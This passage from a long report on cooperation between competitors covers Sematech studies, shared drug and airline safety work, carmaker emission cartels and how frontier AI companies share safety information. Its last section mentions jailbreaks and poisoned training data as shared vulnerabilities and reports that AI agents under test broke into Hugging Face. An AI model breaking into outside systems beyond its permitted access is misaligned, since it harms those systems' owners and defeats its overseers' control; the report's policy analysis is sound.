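Engineers can also misjudge whether sharing a method is worthwhile. One minimill found a way to roll a shape that no other minimill could make, and earned an extra $140 a ton from it. For comparison, making an ordinary ton of wire rod cost a minimill about $284 in 1981. The firm kept the method to itself for several years, until its production people explained it to a competitor at a trade association meeting, which infuriated the sales department.

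The calculation assumes that both firms have equally valuable things to offer, which is seldom true of a leader and a laggard. This imbalance may explain why the stronger firms in Japan's VLSI project worried more about sharing than the weaker ones. Von Hippel also thought rivals could gain by spreading some kinds of knowledge widely, such as technical standards and information about safety hazards.

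Firms can trade know-how only if somebody already has it. If it is valuable enough to justify the legal costs, a firm can license it. Katz and Ordover (1990), in *R&D Cooperation and Competition*, describe this as cooperation after the research is done. Von Hippel saw a need for joint research only when nobody had the know-how yet and no firm would find it worthwhile to develop alone.

### Did Sematech's members get their money's worth?

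When Flamm and Wang reviewed the evidence in 2003, they found only three studies of Sematech that could be considered rigorous. One, by Albert Link, David Teece and William Finan, estimated the rate of return that members earned on a sample of projects completed by April 1993. Members had never kept systematic records of their gains, so the estimate depended on their managers' guesses. The researchers counted a benefit as zero if nobody would put a number on it, and they thought the true returns were probably higher. They did not try to estimate the benefit to the public.

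According to a 1992 press report cited by Irwin and Klenow, Intel believed it had saved $200 to $300 million through better yields and more efficient production, for contributions of about $17 million a year. Intel was not a typical member, since it helped found the consortium and was among those that benefited most from its change of direction.

In a 1996 doctoral thesis, John Horrigan instead studied how share prices moved when Sematech announced technical results. Shares rose strongly for members that both made chips and built systems with them, such as IBM, Digital Equipment, Hewlett-Packard and AT&T, but moved little for members that mainly sold chips, such as Intel and Texas Instruments. One possible explanation is that competition forced chip sellers to pass their savings on to customers, while firms that used their own chips could keep the savings. Non-members' shares also seemed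 to gain a little, which suggests that some of the benefit reached firms outside the consortium.

Irwin and Klenow made the best-known estimate of how joining Sematech affected firms' research spending. They reasoned that if members mainly used Sematech to share research that they would otherwise have repeated, their total spending should fall. If members mainly used it to commit one another to research that none would have done alone because the results would leak, their spending should rise, by at most the 1 per cent of sales that they paid in dues.

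They compared research spending as a share of sales at members and non-members, using accounts from 71 American semiconductor firms between 1970 and 1993. They controlled for each firm's usual level of spending, its age, its spending the year before, and industry-wide effects in each year. They estimated that membership lowered a firm's research spending by between 1 and 1.8 per cent of its sales.

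Taking 1.4 per cent as a rough middle figure, they estimated that the members in their sample would have spent about 300 million dollars more on research in 1991 without Sematech. Those members had sales of 20.7 billion dollars that year and spent 2.2 billion on research. The saving is net of Sematech dues, because firms counted the dues as research spending.

The arithmetic implies that Sematech's research was not a very close substitute for its members' own. If fourteen equal members each pay 1 per cent of sales in dues and the government matches them, the joint budget is 28 per cent of one member's sales. To lower its total spending by 1.4 per cent of sales after paying dues, a member must cut its own research by 2.4 per cent of sales. By this estimate, each dollar spent at Sematech replaced only about nine cents of research at each member, though the fourteen members together saved more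 than a dollar.

Irwin and Klenow concluded that members had mostly been sharing research, and so had done the same amount of useful work for less money. They argued that the government therefore had no reason to subsidise Sematech, because firms should be happy to pay for something that saves them money. They found that members' profits rose compared with non-members', but the dollar was falling at the time, a trade agreement was restraining Japanese competition, and the market was moving from memory chips towards microprocessors. They found no clear effect on investment or productivity.

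### Problems with the best-known estimate

Flamm and Wang obtained some of Irwin and Klenow's data and could not reproduce many of the results. Irwin and Klenow's article had swapped the figures for research as a share of sales with those for research as a share of assets. One estimate, published as a fall of about 1 percentage point, should have been about a hundredth of a point. The estimate that gave more weight to larger firms, a fall of about 1.5 points, held up.

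The sample was also a problem. Of the 71 firms, 12 did not make or design chips. Irwin and Klenow looked for companies whose main business was semiconductors, so they included only six of Sematech's fourteen members and left out IBM, AT&T and the other systems companies whose shares had risen most on Sematech's announcements.

Flamm and Wang also objected to the reasoning. A fall in research spending does not prove that members were cutting out repetition, because firms that coordinate their research also spend less when little of it leaks. The two firms in the worked example did so when the spillover was 0.2 and ended up with higher costs, whereas firms that stop repeating one another's work lose nothing.

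Sharing can also raise research spending. Suppose two companies must each do the same 60 million dollars of preliminary research before a final project of their own that costs 50 million and brings in 100 million. Neither will start alone, because it would spend 110 million to bring in 100 million. If they split the preliminary work, each spends 80 million and both go ahead, even when neither company's research leaks to others. For this reason and others, Flamm and Wang rejected the claim that sharing removes the case for a subsidy.

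When they limited the original data to firms that made or designed chips, and gave more weight to the larger ones, they estimated that Sematech membership eventually reduced research spending by around 2 per cent of sales. They then added 46 firms and extended the data to 1998, but the estimates became less certain. Using a stricter method based on year-to-year changes, they found no reliable effect. They concluded that Sematech had probably lowered its members' research spending somewhat, and that the basic model did not fit the industry well.

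The best evidence that Sematech was worth its dues to most members is that the companies kept paying after federal funding ended in fiscal 1996, and contributed more than they had during the subsidy. It doesn't show whether the government's $100 million a year was well spent. The members who stayed were also paying for a different programme from the one they had founded, and three of the original companies had already left.

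### Which consortia worked

Finding out which kinds of consortium work best requires comparing many of them. In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, Branstetter and Sakakibara compared about 145 that the Japanese government sponsored between 1980 and 1992. They counted the patents each member applied for in the consortium's field before, during and after the project, and compared them with those of similar firms that had not joined.

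Consortium members' patenting rose faster than other firms'. The gain looked large in the simplest comparison, but it shrank to about 5 per cent when Branstetter and Sakakibara allowed for differences between individual firms and consortia. Patenting also levelled off towards the end of a typical project and then picked up. The researchers suspected that firms were holding inventions back, because the government often required patents from joint work to belong to the consortium, while a company that waited until the project was over could keep the patent. Sematech avoided this problem by letting member companies own what their engineers on loan invented.

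Branstetter and Sakakibara used members' earlier patents to measure how much their research overlapped, and market data on 591 kinds of product to measure how often they competed. Consortia did better when members worked in similar technical fields and so could learn more from each other. They did somewhat worse when members sold competing products, although this result was less robust. They did best on research that the companies' own research managers rated as basic.

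Chipmakers scored high on both overlap and rivalry, which have opposite effects. The consortium members that Branstetter and Sakakibara studied generally competed less directly than the chipmakers did. On average, a firm competed with a given partner in only about a sixth of its markets, partly because officials tried to bring together companies with complementary skills. The study's results therefore apply better to consortia of firms in neighbouring markets than to fourteen companies that all sell chips. Patents also don't capture the unwritten know-how that chipmakers cared about most.

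American evidence points the same way on rivalry but is less encouraging about the returns. Adams and Link (2017), in *The Structure and Performance of U.S. Research Joint Ventures*, used a 2004 survey of 397 participating firms to study 142 ventures supported by NIST's Advanced Technology Program, which paid half the cost. The average venture had between five and six members and a budget of $11.6 million.

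Only 22 per cent of the firms had earned any revenue from new products, and total revenue came to 9 per cent of the project budgets. To cover their costs, the ventures would have needed future revenue about thirteen times what they had earned so far. Adams and Link thought this very unlikely. They thought earnings were low because many partners could become rivals. The firms did research together but developed products separately, and 31 per cent said the venture's new intellectual property was not protected. Adams and Link think ventures between suppliers and their customers would do better, because both gain from the same success.

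Revenue from new products is a harsh test of precompetitive research, though, because it misses gains such as reduced factory waste. The program also deliberately chose risky work. Few firms described their most important partner as a competitor, so Adams and Link had to infer that rivalry caused much of the harm. Dyer and Powell, who drew on interviews about 18 of the program's ventures in car manufacturing, also found that ventures between direct competitors did worse, as did those with more than eight members. But they warned that their sample was small and that joint work between competitors might turn out either very well or very badly.

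Majewski points out in *How Do Consortia Organize Collaborative R&D?* that rivals in a joint venture may do less than their share or quietly take a partner's technology. Sematech's fixed dues and its shift to working on suppliers' machines reduced both risks.

### Four conditions for sharing

These findings and the chipmakers' experience suggest four conditions under which rivals can sensibly share research. The conditions are this report's synthesis, not an established test from the economic literature.

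**Duplication** means that firms do the same research separately. Pooling that research saves money even if none of the results would leak to rivals, and Irwin and Klenow interpreted the fall in members' spending as this kind of saving.

**Leakage** means the result would spread anyway. A firm that shares such a result gives up little, and joint funding makes up for each firm's reluctance to pay for something its rivals will get free. But this works only if most of the firms that benefit are members. If results leak to outsiders, members have a reason to leave and wait for them, as Sematech's critics warned.

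**Low differentiation** means that customers do not choose between rivals based on the results of the research. Von Hippel's ΔR is then small, because being the only firm with the knowledge would not win much business. Research that makes a product much cheaper can fail this condition even if customers never see the research, because they also choose on price.

**Separability** means that a firm can hand over the work without also handing over its private know-how. The condition comes from the chipmakers, since the economists' models mostly assume it. AT&T's memory recipe is the clearest example of work that did not meet this condition.

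Duplication and leakage give rivals something to gain from pooling research, and either may be enough. Low differentiation limits what a firm loses by sharing, and separability limits how much else it must reveal. Research that clearly fails either of these last two conditions will probably stay private, however much money the firms could save. The table applies the conditions to two things that chipmakers shared and two that they kept private.

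| Condition | Wafer carriers (shared) | Machine reliability tests (shared) | Process recipes (private) | Chip designs (private) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplication | Yes. Each firm would pay for its own adapters | Yes. Each buyer would repeat the trial | Partly. Firms solve similar problems for different chips | Little. Firms design different products |
| Leakage | Yes. Toolmakers build for every customer | Mostly. Toolmakers sell the improved machine widely | Slow. The finished chip reveals little of the recipe | Partly. Rivals can buy the chip and study it |
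| Low differentiation | Yes | Yes | No. The recipe affects cost, speed and yield | No. Customers choose chips by design |
| Separability | Yes | Mostly, if the test covers one step | No. It depends on the firm's know-how | Yes. Design firms send files to outside manufacturers |

Chip designs show that research can be easy to separate and still not worth pooling. A company that only designs chips sends its complete design to a manufacturer and could easily give the same file to a rival, but it doesn't, because the design is what it sells. Recipes are hard to separate, and firms also compete on them. Reliability tests are the hardest of the four to classify, because the most useful ones, like Selete's, run a machine as part of a full recipe.

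The conditions came partly from the history of chipmaking, so their fit with these cases is not surprising. Von Hippel's steel mills are a better test, and at first the conditions seem to fail it. Minimills sold mostly standard products, so customers chose largely on price, and almost any process improvement could lower it. Yet engineers shared such improvements freely.

The conditions probably apply to a particular piece of know-how, not to a whole field. One mill was trying a flatter furnace roof so that workers could load scrap a little faster. A rival could have worked that out for itself, and no customer would have changed supplier because of it. But under these conditions, the rolling method that earned an extra $140 a ton should have stayed secret, as the sales department thought, because customers wanted the shape it produced and could not get it from any other minimill.

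## What happened when other industries treated safety as shared ground?

Research can meet all four conditions for sharing and still be bad for the public, because the conditions cover only what the firms stand to gain or lose. In safety research, rivals can share what they know about a hazard, which makes it cheaper for each to reduce it. But they can also agree on how much each will do about the hazard, which may stop any of them from doing more.

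Drug companies and U.S. airlines have pooled safety knowledge for years, apparently with good results. Carmakers in Detroit, and later in Germany, also worked together on technical problems, but competition authorities accused them of using that work to hold back cleaner cars.

### Drug companies and the kidney tests

At least a third of the compounds that enter drug development fail because they damage organs, according to Nature Biotechnology. Companies first look for this damage in animals, partly by measuring biomarkers, molecules in blood or urine whose levels change when an organ is injured. The usual kidney markers, such as creatinine in the blood, often reveal an injury too late to prevent severe harm, according to C-Path's *FDA accepts qualification plan for urine biomarker panel*.

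A company with a better marker still had to persuade the regulator that would decide whether its drug could be tried in people. Scientists must test many different substances to show that the marker rises when a substance injures the kidney and stays flat when it doesn't, and they must check each result against the animal's tissue. One company's studies may cover too few substances to provide enough evidence.

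The Critical Path Institute (C-Path), a nonprofit organisation, set up the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium to do this work jointly. Technology Networks' *FDA, European Medicines Agency to Consider Additional Test Results* lists scientists from 16 drug companies as members, and membership later grew to 18 companies. The companies pooled their testing methods and animal data on the markers but kept their compounds private. A rival could learn very little about how to make a drug from the fact that a marker rose in rats whose kidneys the drug had damaged.

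In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its European counterpart accepted seven of the consortium's kidney markers for limited use in drug development. Japan's regulator later accepted kidney markers too. Once regulators accept a marker for a stated purpose, a step they call qualification, any company can use it for that purpose without proving again that it works.

Qualifying a marker for use in people took longer. The FDA did so for the first time in 2018, when it accepted a measure combining six urine markers, according to BioCentury's *FDA grants first qualification of a clinical safety biomarker* (2018). Companies could use it only in early trials with healthy volunteers, and only alongside the traditional tests. The FDA has since accepted a plan for qualifying a panel of eight markers, a step that comes before qualifying the panel itself.

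These are real regulatory achievements, but they don't measure how many patients' kidneys the new tests have saved, or how many useful drugs have survived because doctors could watch for early damage. Janet Woodcock, a senior FDA official, hoped in 2008 that the tests would lead to both.

The kidney markers fit the four conditions well. Without collaboration, each company would have had to validate them alone, and once regulators accept a marker, everyone can use it. Patients do not choose medicines based on which safety tests were run on rats. A company with a better private test might gain something by abandoning dangerous compounds sooner than its rivals, but a test that regulators trust is more valuable, and regulators wanted more evidence than one company was likely to have. According to C-Path's *Predictive Safety Testing Consortium*, American, European and Japanese regulators all advised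 the members during the work.

### Airlines and the flights that nearly went wrong

American airlines share more sensitive information, their records of what goes wrong on their own flights. The effort began after a series of fatal crashes. In February 1997 a White House commission set a goal of cutting the rate of fatal accidents by 80 per cent within ten years, as Matthews (2007) recounts in *A Stellar CAST*. Later that year government agencies, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, or CAST. It studied the causes of accidents and recommended changes, which airlines adopted voluntarily.

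As accidents became rarer, there were fewer to learn from, so in 2007 government and industry set up a second programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), to look for warning signs in data from flights that had landed safely. MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, analyses the data. The federal road safety agency, which was interested in the airlines' methods, reported that by 2016 the programme had 45 member airlines and data from operators accounting for 99 per cent of American carriers' commercial flights (NHTSA, 2016).

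Members avoid repeating each other's work, and they can also spot hazards that none would notice alone. Suppose that an awkward approach to one airport sets off a cockpit warning once in 10,000 landings. An airline that lands there 5,000 times a year will get about one warning every two years, and may put it down to the crew. Twenty such airlines that pool their reports will see about ten warnings a year, all in the same place. No airline could have found the pattern by spending more on its own research.

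In 2009, CAST adopted three safety measures after ASIAS analysed alerts from systems that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. A year later, according to ASIAS's own account, the programme began letting each airline compare its safety performance with a combined figure for the others. Sematech's blind benchmarking had given chipmakers a similar comparison.

Airlines also seem to have little to gain from keeping safety lessons to themselves. Passengers mostly compare prices and timetables, and a crash at one airline may make them nervous about flying with any of them. *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* reports that CAST's members decided early on that airlines would not compete on safety, and notes that airlines don't advertise themselves as safer than their rivals. It recommends the airlines' example to the AI industry, as AI companies themselves have done.

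The best-known result is that the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. MITRE's programme manager credits CAST with the whole fall. The Federal Aviation Administration, in *Out Front on Airline Safety*, also credits new aircraft, regulations and other activities. Hardly any of the improvement can be due to the pooled flight data, because ASIAS, which analyses that data, did not finish its first study until 2008.

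Flying was also becoming safer worldwide. *Leading the Global Aviation System to the Next Level of Safety*, by Slater and Leone, cites a calculation by Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that the risk of death per boarding fell by 96 per cent over 50 years. If the decline was steady, it was about 6 per cent a year, or 47 per cent in a decade. The American fall was much steeper, so CAST may well have made a large difference, but some of the improvement would probably have happened without it.

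The data programme that followed is harder to judge. CAST aimed to halve the remaining risk between 2010 and 2025, but fatal crashes are so rare that a single one can change the figures greatly. ASIAS began studying the risk of midair collisions in 2008. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people.

### The smog agreement

By the early 1950s it was clear that cars were causing much of America's smog. In July 1955 the carmakers agreed to license one another's patents on pollution controls and to exchange technical data through a committee of their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association. Chip consortia later did much the same. But according to the court opinion *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (Real, 1973), the carmakers also agreed not to publish their results or offer a finished device to the public unless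 all of them consented, so one company could in effect prevent another from selling a cleaner car.

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. It accused them of conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls, and in buying patents on such equipment from outsiders. Fifteen states alleged in the State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970) that the companies had agreed to install new equipment only on a common date, and had then agreed at least three times to try to postpone that date.

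One example was positive crankcase ventilation, which sends gases that leak past the pistons back into the engine to burn. The states alleged that carmakers could have fitted it nationwide for the 1962 model year, and that some were willing to, but that the companies agreed in 1961 to wait until 1963 everywhere except California. The states also alleged that the companies delayed an improved version that California's pollution board had indicated it would require.

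The companies denied wrongdoing and settled the Justice Department's case in October 1969 without admitting liability. No court ever decided whether the allegations were true. A grand jury had investigated for eighteen months without indicting anyone, as the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California noted in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). Real, who had seen the evidence both sides gathered for the later lawsuits, called the results of the joint research "less than spectacular" and wrote that some companies had often used the 1955 agreement for selfish ends. But he also found that the patent agreement was not illegal in itself.

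Chrysler had warned that the charges would "inevitably inhibit" joint work on pollution, according to Time's *Autos*. The settlement did restrict such work by stopping the companies from sharing confidential information about their emission controls and from presenting a united front to regulators, according to the summary published with Curtis (1982), *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc*. In 1981 the Justice Department agreed to let the settlement lapse, but Judge Jesse Curtis blocked this because the department had not explained its decision to the public or asked for comments.

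He approved a narrower version a year later. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) let the carmakers do joint research on pollution controls, but they still could not agree to delay installing the controls or restrict one another's decisions about when to install them. They also had to license their older pollution patents to anyone for free.

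The court also kept a rule that carmakers could submit a joint statement on a proposed emission standard but could not agree to withhold their individual views. Regulators often learn what is technically possible from the companies they regulate. If one carmaker says it can meet a tougher limit next year, regulators have grounds to demand it of the others. An agreement to stay silent would keep that information from them.

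The settlement may have restored competition, since by 1973 even the lawyers suing the carmakers conceded that the companies were "competing like crazy". But it did not address the smog that any delay had already caused. More than twenty states and many cities asked the courts to make the companies fit pollution controls to old cars at their own expense. An appeal court dismissed the cases in 1976 because the harm was environmental and antitrust law could protect only competition, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *In Re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976).

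### The diesel tanks

The German carmakers' case is better documented, because the companies admitted taking part and the authorities explained what they would allow. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which pollute the air. Carmakers can remove most of these gases by spraying a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust. The solution has its own tank, which drivers dislike refilling.

Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings about these systems. Between June 2009 and October 2014 they agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills. They also reached a common view of how much fluid an average car would use.

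Tank size sounds as harmless as wafer size, but it limits how well a car can clean its exhaust:

fluid used per kilometre = tank size ÷ distance between refills

Suppose carmakers agree on a 20-litre tank and 20,000 kilometres between refills. A car can then use only one litre for every 1,000 kilometres. An engineer who wants to use 1.5 litres, to remove more of the pollution, needs either a 30-litre tank or a refill every 13,300 kilometres. If the companies keep to both figures, none can offer a car that removes much more pollution than the rest.

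In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen 502 million euros and BMW 373 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. According to the Commission's announcement, reprinted by EACCNY as *EU Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition*, the companies had the technology to reduce emissions more than the law required but avoided competing to use it fully. This was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development.

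On the same day, the Commission's competition department wrote to the carmakers to say which of their other joint activities it would not take action against. The table combines that letter, the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), with the conduct the Commission punished. The letter gives the department's view and is not a formal decision.

| What the carmakers did together | Outcome | Main reason |
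|---|---|---|
| Agreed tank sizes and distances between refills | Punished | Limited choice, and cleaning beyond the legal minimum |
| Exchanged figures on assumed average fluid use, and reached a common view | Punished | Removed uncertainty about what rivals would do |
| Developed a software platform for dosing the fluid | Accepted | Each company set the doses for its own models |
| Focused joint development on liquid systems | Accepted | Each could develop and sell other technologies |
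| Standardised the filler neck | Accepted | Any bottle or pump would fit, with no effect on cleaning |
| Wrote quality requirements for parts | Accepted | These were minimums, and each could demand more |
| Discussed quality standards for the fluid | Accepted | Producers could make one fluid for every car |
| Discussed how to warn drivers to refill | Accepted | Customers were unlikely to choose a car by its warning |
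| Discussed building a supply network for the fluid | Accepted | Cars needed it, and companies shared only anonymous, combined data on demand |
| Prepared a common position on future emission laws | Accepted | Limited to lobbying, and not a cover for coordinating in the market |

The Commission had also investigated joint work on particle filters for petrol engines. It dropped that part of the case for lack of evidence, so the carmakers could not take the decision as approval.

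The table's most useful comparison is between two kinds of information about AdBlue use. The carmakers could combine anonymous data to tell fuel companies how much AdBlue drivers would need, but they could not tell one another how much each expected its own cars to use. A company that knows its rivals won't clean exhaust more thoroughly has less reason to do so itself.

BMW argued that the talks had done no harm. Michael Rebstock wrote for the company in *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* that the talks were meant to get a supply network built, that BMW had fitted tanks well above the agreed size, and that the Commission had dropped most of its original charges. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Breaks New Ground by Fining German Carmakers*, the Commission did not have to prove that the agreement had affected any car, because it treated the agreement as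 illegal by nature. The Commission made no finding on whether the companies had cleaned exhaust to a higher standard than the law required. The case therefore shows clearly what the Commission forbids but gives little evidence of how much extra pollution the talks caused.

South Korea's regulator drew the line elsewhere. In February 2023 it fined Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Audi and Volkswagen 42.3 billion won over the dosing software, its first penalty for collusion in research and development, Asia Economy reported. The regulator concluded that the companies had agreed to introduce software that used less fluid. The European department had accepted the joint platform "as such", on the basis that each company then set its own doses. The regulators seem to disagree mainly about what the engineers had agreed. A shared program becomes a joint limit if the companies also agree how much fluid it will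 spray, rather than each deciding for itself.

### Sharing knowledge and agreeing on a level

Airlines that decide not to compete on safety sound like carmakers that decide not to compete on clean exhaust, but each airline can still go further on its own. An airline that learns of a dangerous approach from the pooled data can retrain its pilots sooner or more thoroughly than CAST recommends. Similarly, a drug company can run extra kidney tests that no regulator has asked for. In the smog case, a carmaker with a finished device allegedly had to wait for the others.

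Freedom to do more also mattered to the European department, which accepted common minimums for parts and a common focus for research because each company could go beyond them. The Commission has since included that freedom in its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. A&O Shearman's *Revised EU rules on horizontal cooperation agreements* lists the conditions under which rivals can safely agree on a sustainability standard. Companies must be free to adopt a higher standard, and they may not exchange sensitive information that isn't needed for the standard.

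Regulators were involved in all four industries, so having one does not guarantee a good result. American and European carmakers were both subject to emission rules, but the regulators who wrote them did not run the joint work. In the drug consortium, regulators advised the scientists and then judged the results for themselves. The FAA takes part in CAST, expects airlines to act on the risks that CAST and ASIAS identify, and sends inspectors to follow up. It also sets minimum rules that airlines cannot bargain away among themselves.

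Airlines and drug companies had stronger reasons to be safe than carmakers had to cut exhaust, so the comparison is not entirely fair to the carmakers' methods. A toxic compound means a failed trial for its developer, and an airline that has a crash loses lives, aircraft and customers. Exhaust mostly harms people other than the car's owner, who may have to pay more for a cleaner car or refill it more often. A carmaker that goes further than its rivals therefore risks losing sales, which makes it attractive for them all to agree on a limit. The same rules for sharing data might have worked less well in Detroit than they did for the airlines.

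Rivals can also hold safety back by agreeing on what to tell customers. In April 2025 the Commission fined fifteen carmakers and their European trade association about 458 million euros for an agreement, lasting more than 15 years, on recycling old cars (EUbusiness, *Brussels fines manufacturers EUR 458m over car recycling cartel*). Britain's competition authority, the CMA, imposed fines of nearly 78 million pounds in a parallel case, *Anti-competitive conduct in relation to vehicle recycling and advertising of recycling-related features*, which, as its title indicates, also covered advertising. An airline is on firm legal ground if it decides for itself to say nothing about its safety record, but a formal agreement among airlines to keep quiet would be harder to defend.

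## What do frontier AI companies share with each other now, and who decides?

By late 2026 the leading American AI companies were warning one another about attacks on their models and about dangerous things the models could do. They also published some of their safety methods for anyone to use, but kept secret nearly everything about how they trained their models. The companies themselves decided what to share. Officials encouraged them to work on safety, and Congress was considering a list of subjects they could discuss without legal risk, but no American law required them to tell a rival anything.

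### The Frontier Model Forum

The main private channel for sharing is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later, and the Forum still had those six members in June 2026, when its director testified to Congress (Meserole, 2026).

In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum had spent about a year working with the members' technical experts and lawyers to decide what the companies could exchange. The table lists the three categories they settled on. Its last column is an inference about each category, not part of the agreement.

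| Category | Examples | What else a rival might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), harmful material planted in training data | Little, since anyone can try the same prompt on another model |
| Threats | Who is trying to break into the companies' systems, and how | Something about the victim's security, but little about its models |
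| Capabilities of concern | Signs that a model could help make a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks or act on its own | How capable the model is, and perhaps how testers found out |

Jailbreaks meet the four conditions for sharing about as well as wafer carriers did. Each company would otherwise have to find the same tricks for itself, and attackers pass them around anyway. Few customers choose a model because it resists one particular trick, and a company can share a prompt without revealing how it trained anything. Information about capabilities of concern is harder to share, because a company that warns its rivals that its new model can plan a cyberattack also tells them how good the model is at programming.

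Members of the Frontier Model Forum have used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to the Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026. The update said the Forum had also used this material to write guidance and build test sets for questions about biology and computer security that could come from either a scientist or an attacker. It gave no figures and did not name a model that the sharing had made safer. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found very few public details about how the exchange works. The agreement is not public, as a commenter pointed out in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders cannot tell how it is enforced.

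The members also agreed that a recipient may use the information only for nine listed purposes, such as detecting threats, testing models and improving safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Sematech's agreement with the Department of Defense had a similar limit.

Such limits are hard to enforce when members share facts. Like the researchers at IMEC, an AI researcher who hears what a rival's model can do cannot easily forget it. One of the nine purposes, generating artificial training examples to fix known safety gaps, is also close to ordinary product development, because the people who do that work may also train the model to be more useful.

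The agreement unsurprisingly does not cover training data, computing budgets or release plans. Its three categories also leave out alignment training methods and interpretability findings. Members may use a warning in their own safety research, but the agreement does not call for them to share that research. It also excludes more ordinary harms, such as fraud and biased decisions, because the Frontier Model Forum chose risks that are serious and distinctive to the most advanced models. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page still listed the same three categories in mid-2026.

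The companies may have stretched the agreement in one case. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum to share ways of detecting distillation by Chinese companies, according to the business commentary *Frontier Model Forum*, which cites Bloomberg. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Detecting it is partly a safety matter, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. But it also protects the three companies' investments from competitors, so sharing these methods would make commercial sense even if the copies were safe.

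### What companies publish and what they keep back

Companies share some information by publishing it. The Frontier Model Forum requires members to make public how they evaluate and reduce the risks of their models, according to its *Membership* page. Companies also usually release a document with each major model that describes its safety test results. Anthropic has published several ways of jailbreaking models, and OpenAI publishes reports on people who misuse its products. The Forum briefed researchers at the other member companies on both.

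Companies used to publish far more about capabilities. In 2017 Google researchers described the transformer, the network design that most large language models still use, and Google's competitors built their own products on it. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, 175 billion adjustable values, and the mixture of texts in its training data. Three years later, its *GPT-4 Technical Report* omitted both, along with the hardware and the training method, and cited competition and safety as reasons.

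Those two reasons are hard to separate. Publishing a training recipe helps careless or hostile developers, but it also helps OpenAI's competitors, so a company interested only in profit would have made the same decision. In 2024, OpenAI released a model that works through problems in writing before answering, and it gave a similar mix of reasons, including competitive advantage, for hiding the full working from users. This also deprived outside safety researchers of useful evidence about how the model reaches its answers.

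The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had also tightened its internal review of research and was delaying some "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months.

Safety research may go unpublished for the same reasons, or because it makes a company's product look bad. The commenter who noted that the Forum's agreement is secret also suggested that a company's lawyers and press officers might let researchers share an alarming result with other laboratories through the Forum, even if they would not let them publish it. The result would then reach the people best able to use it, but not university researchers, smaller developers or the public.

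### A standards body without a supervisor

In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it was working more closely with two other members of the Forum, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said on 15 September that it had been talking to them about safety for several weeks (*OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, Claims Journal, 2026, reprinted from Bloomberg).

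That summer, a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Three days before Lehane spoke, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the incident in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier AI company should act as if this one had happened to it. Lehane cited as a precedent airlines, which treat one another's near misses in much the same way.

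The companies were planning a body to set AI standards. OpenAI said it would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). FINRA writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms, which fund it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed an AI version in July. FINRA is supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

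The AI body would have no such supervisor. In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies wanted federal oversight at first, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

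A fuller summary by 李 (2026), *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed new AI regulation. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved. So the government had a say in who would draw the line, and it left that to the companies.

According to 李, the Authority's four main tasks would be to support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and certify independent auditors. None of these is joint research. The Authority would be more like the committees that agreed on wafer carriers than like Sematech's laboratory, and a company could follow its rules without learning much about its rivals' models.

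The working group had not decided whether the Authority should also test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this. Some members thought the Center lacked the resources to keep up and wanted additional tests, but they had not settled how the two bodies would divide the work. The companies also had not said what the Authority could do to a developer that broke its rules.

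They had not agreed on membership either. The Authority would define which models are advanced enough to need evaluation, and the organisers did not expect the first round to include Meta or many open-weight developers, which let anyone download their models. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted the approach, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes set up a new organisation to respond to public concern without solving the problem.

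The companies hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. No public report of a launch had appeared by early December.

### The White House Accord

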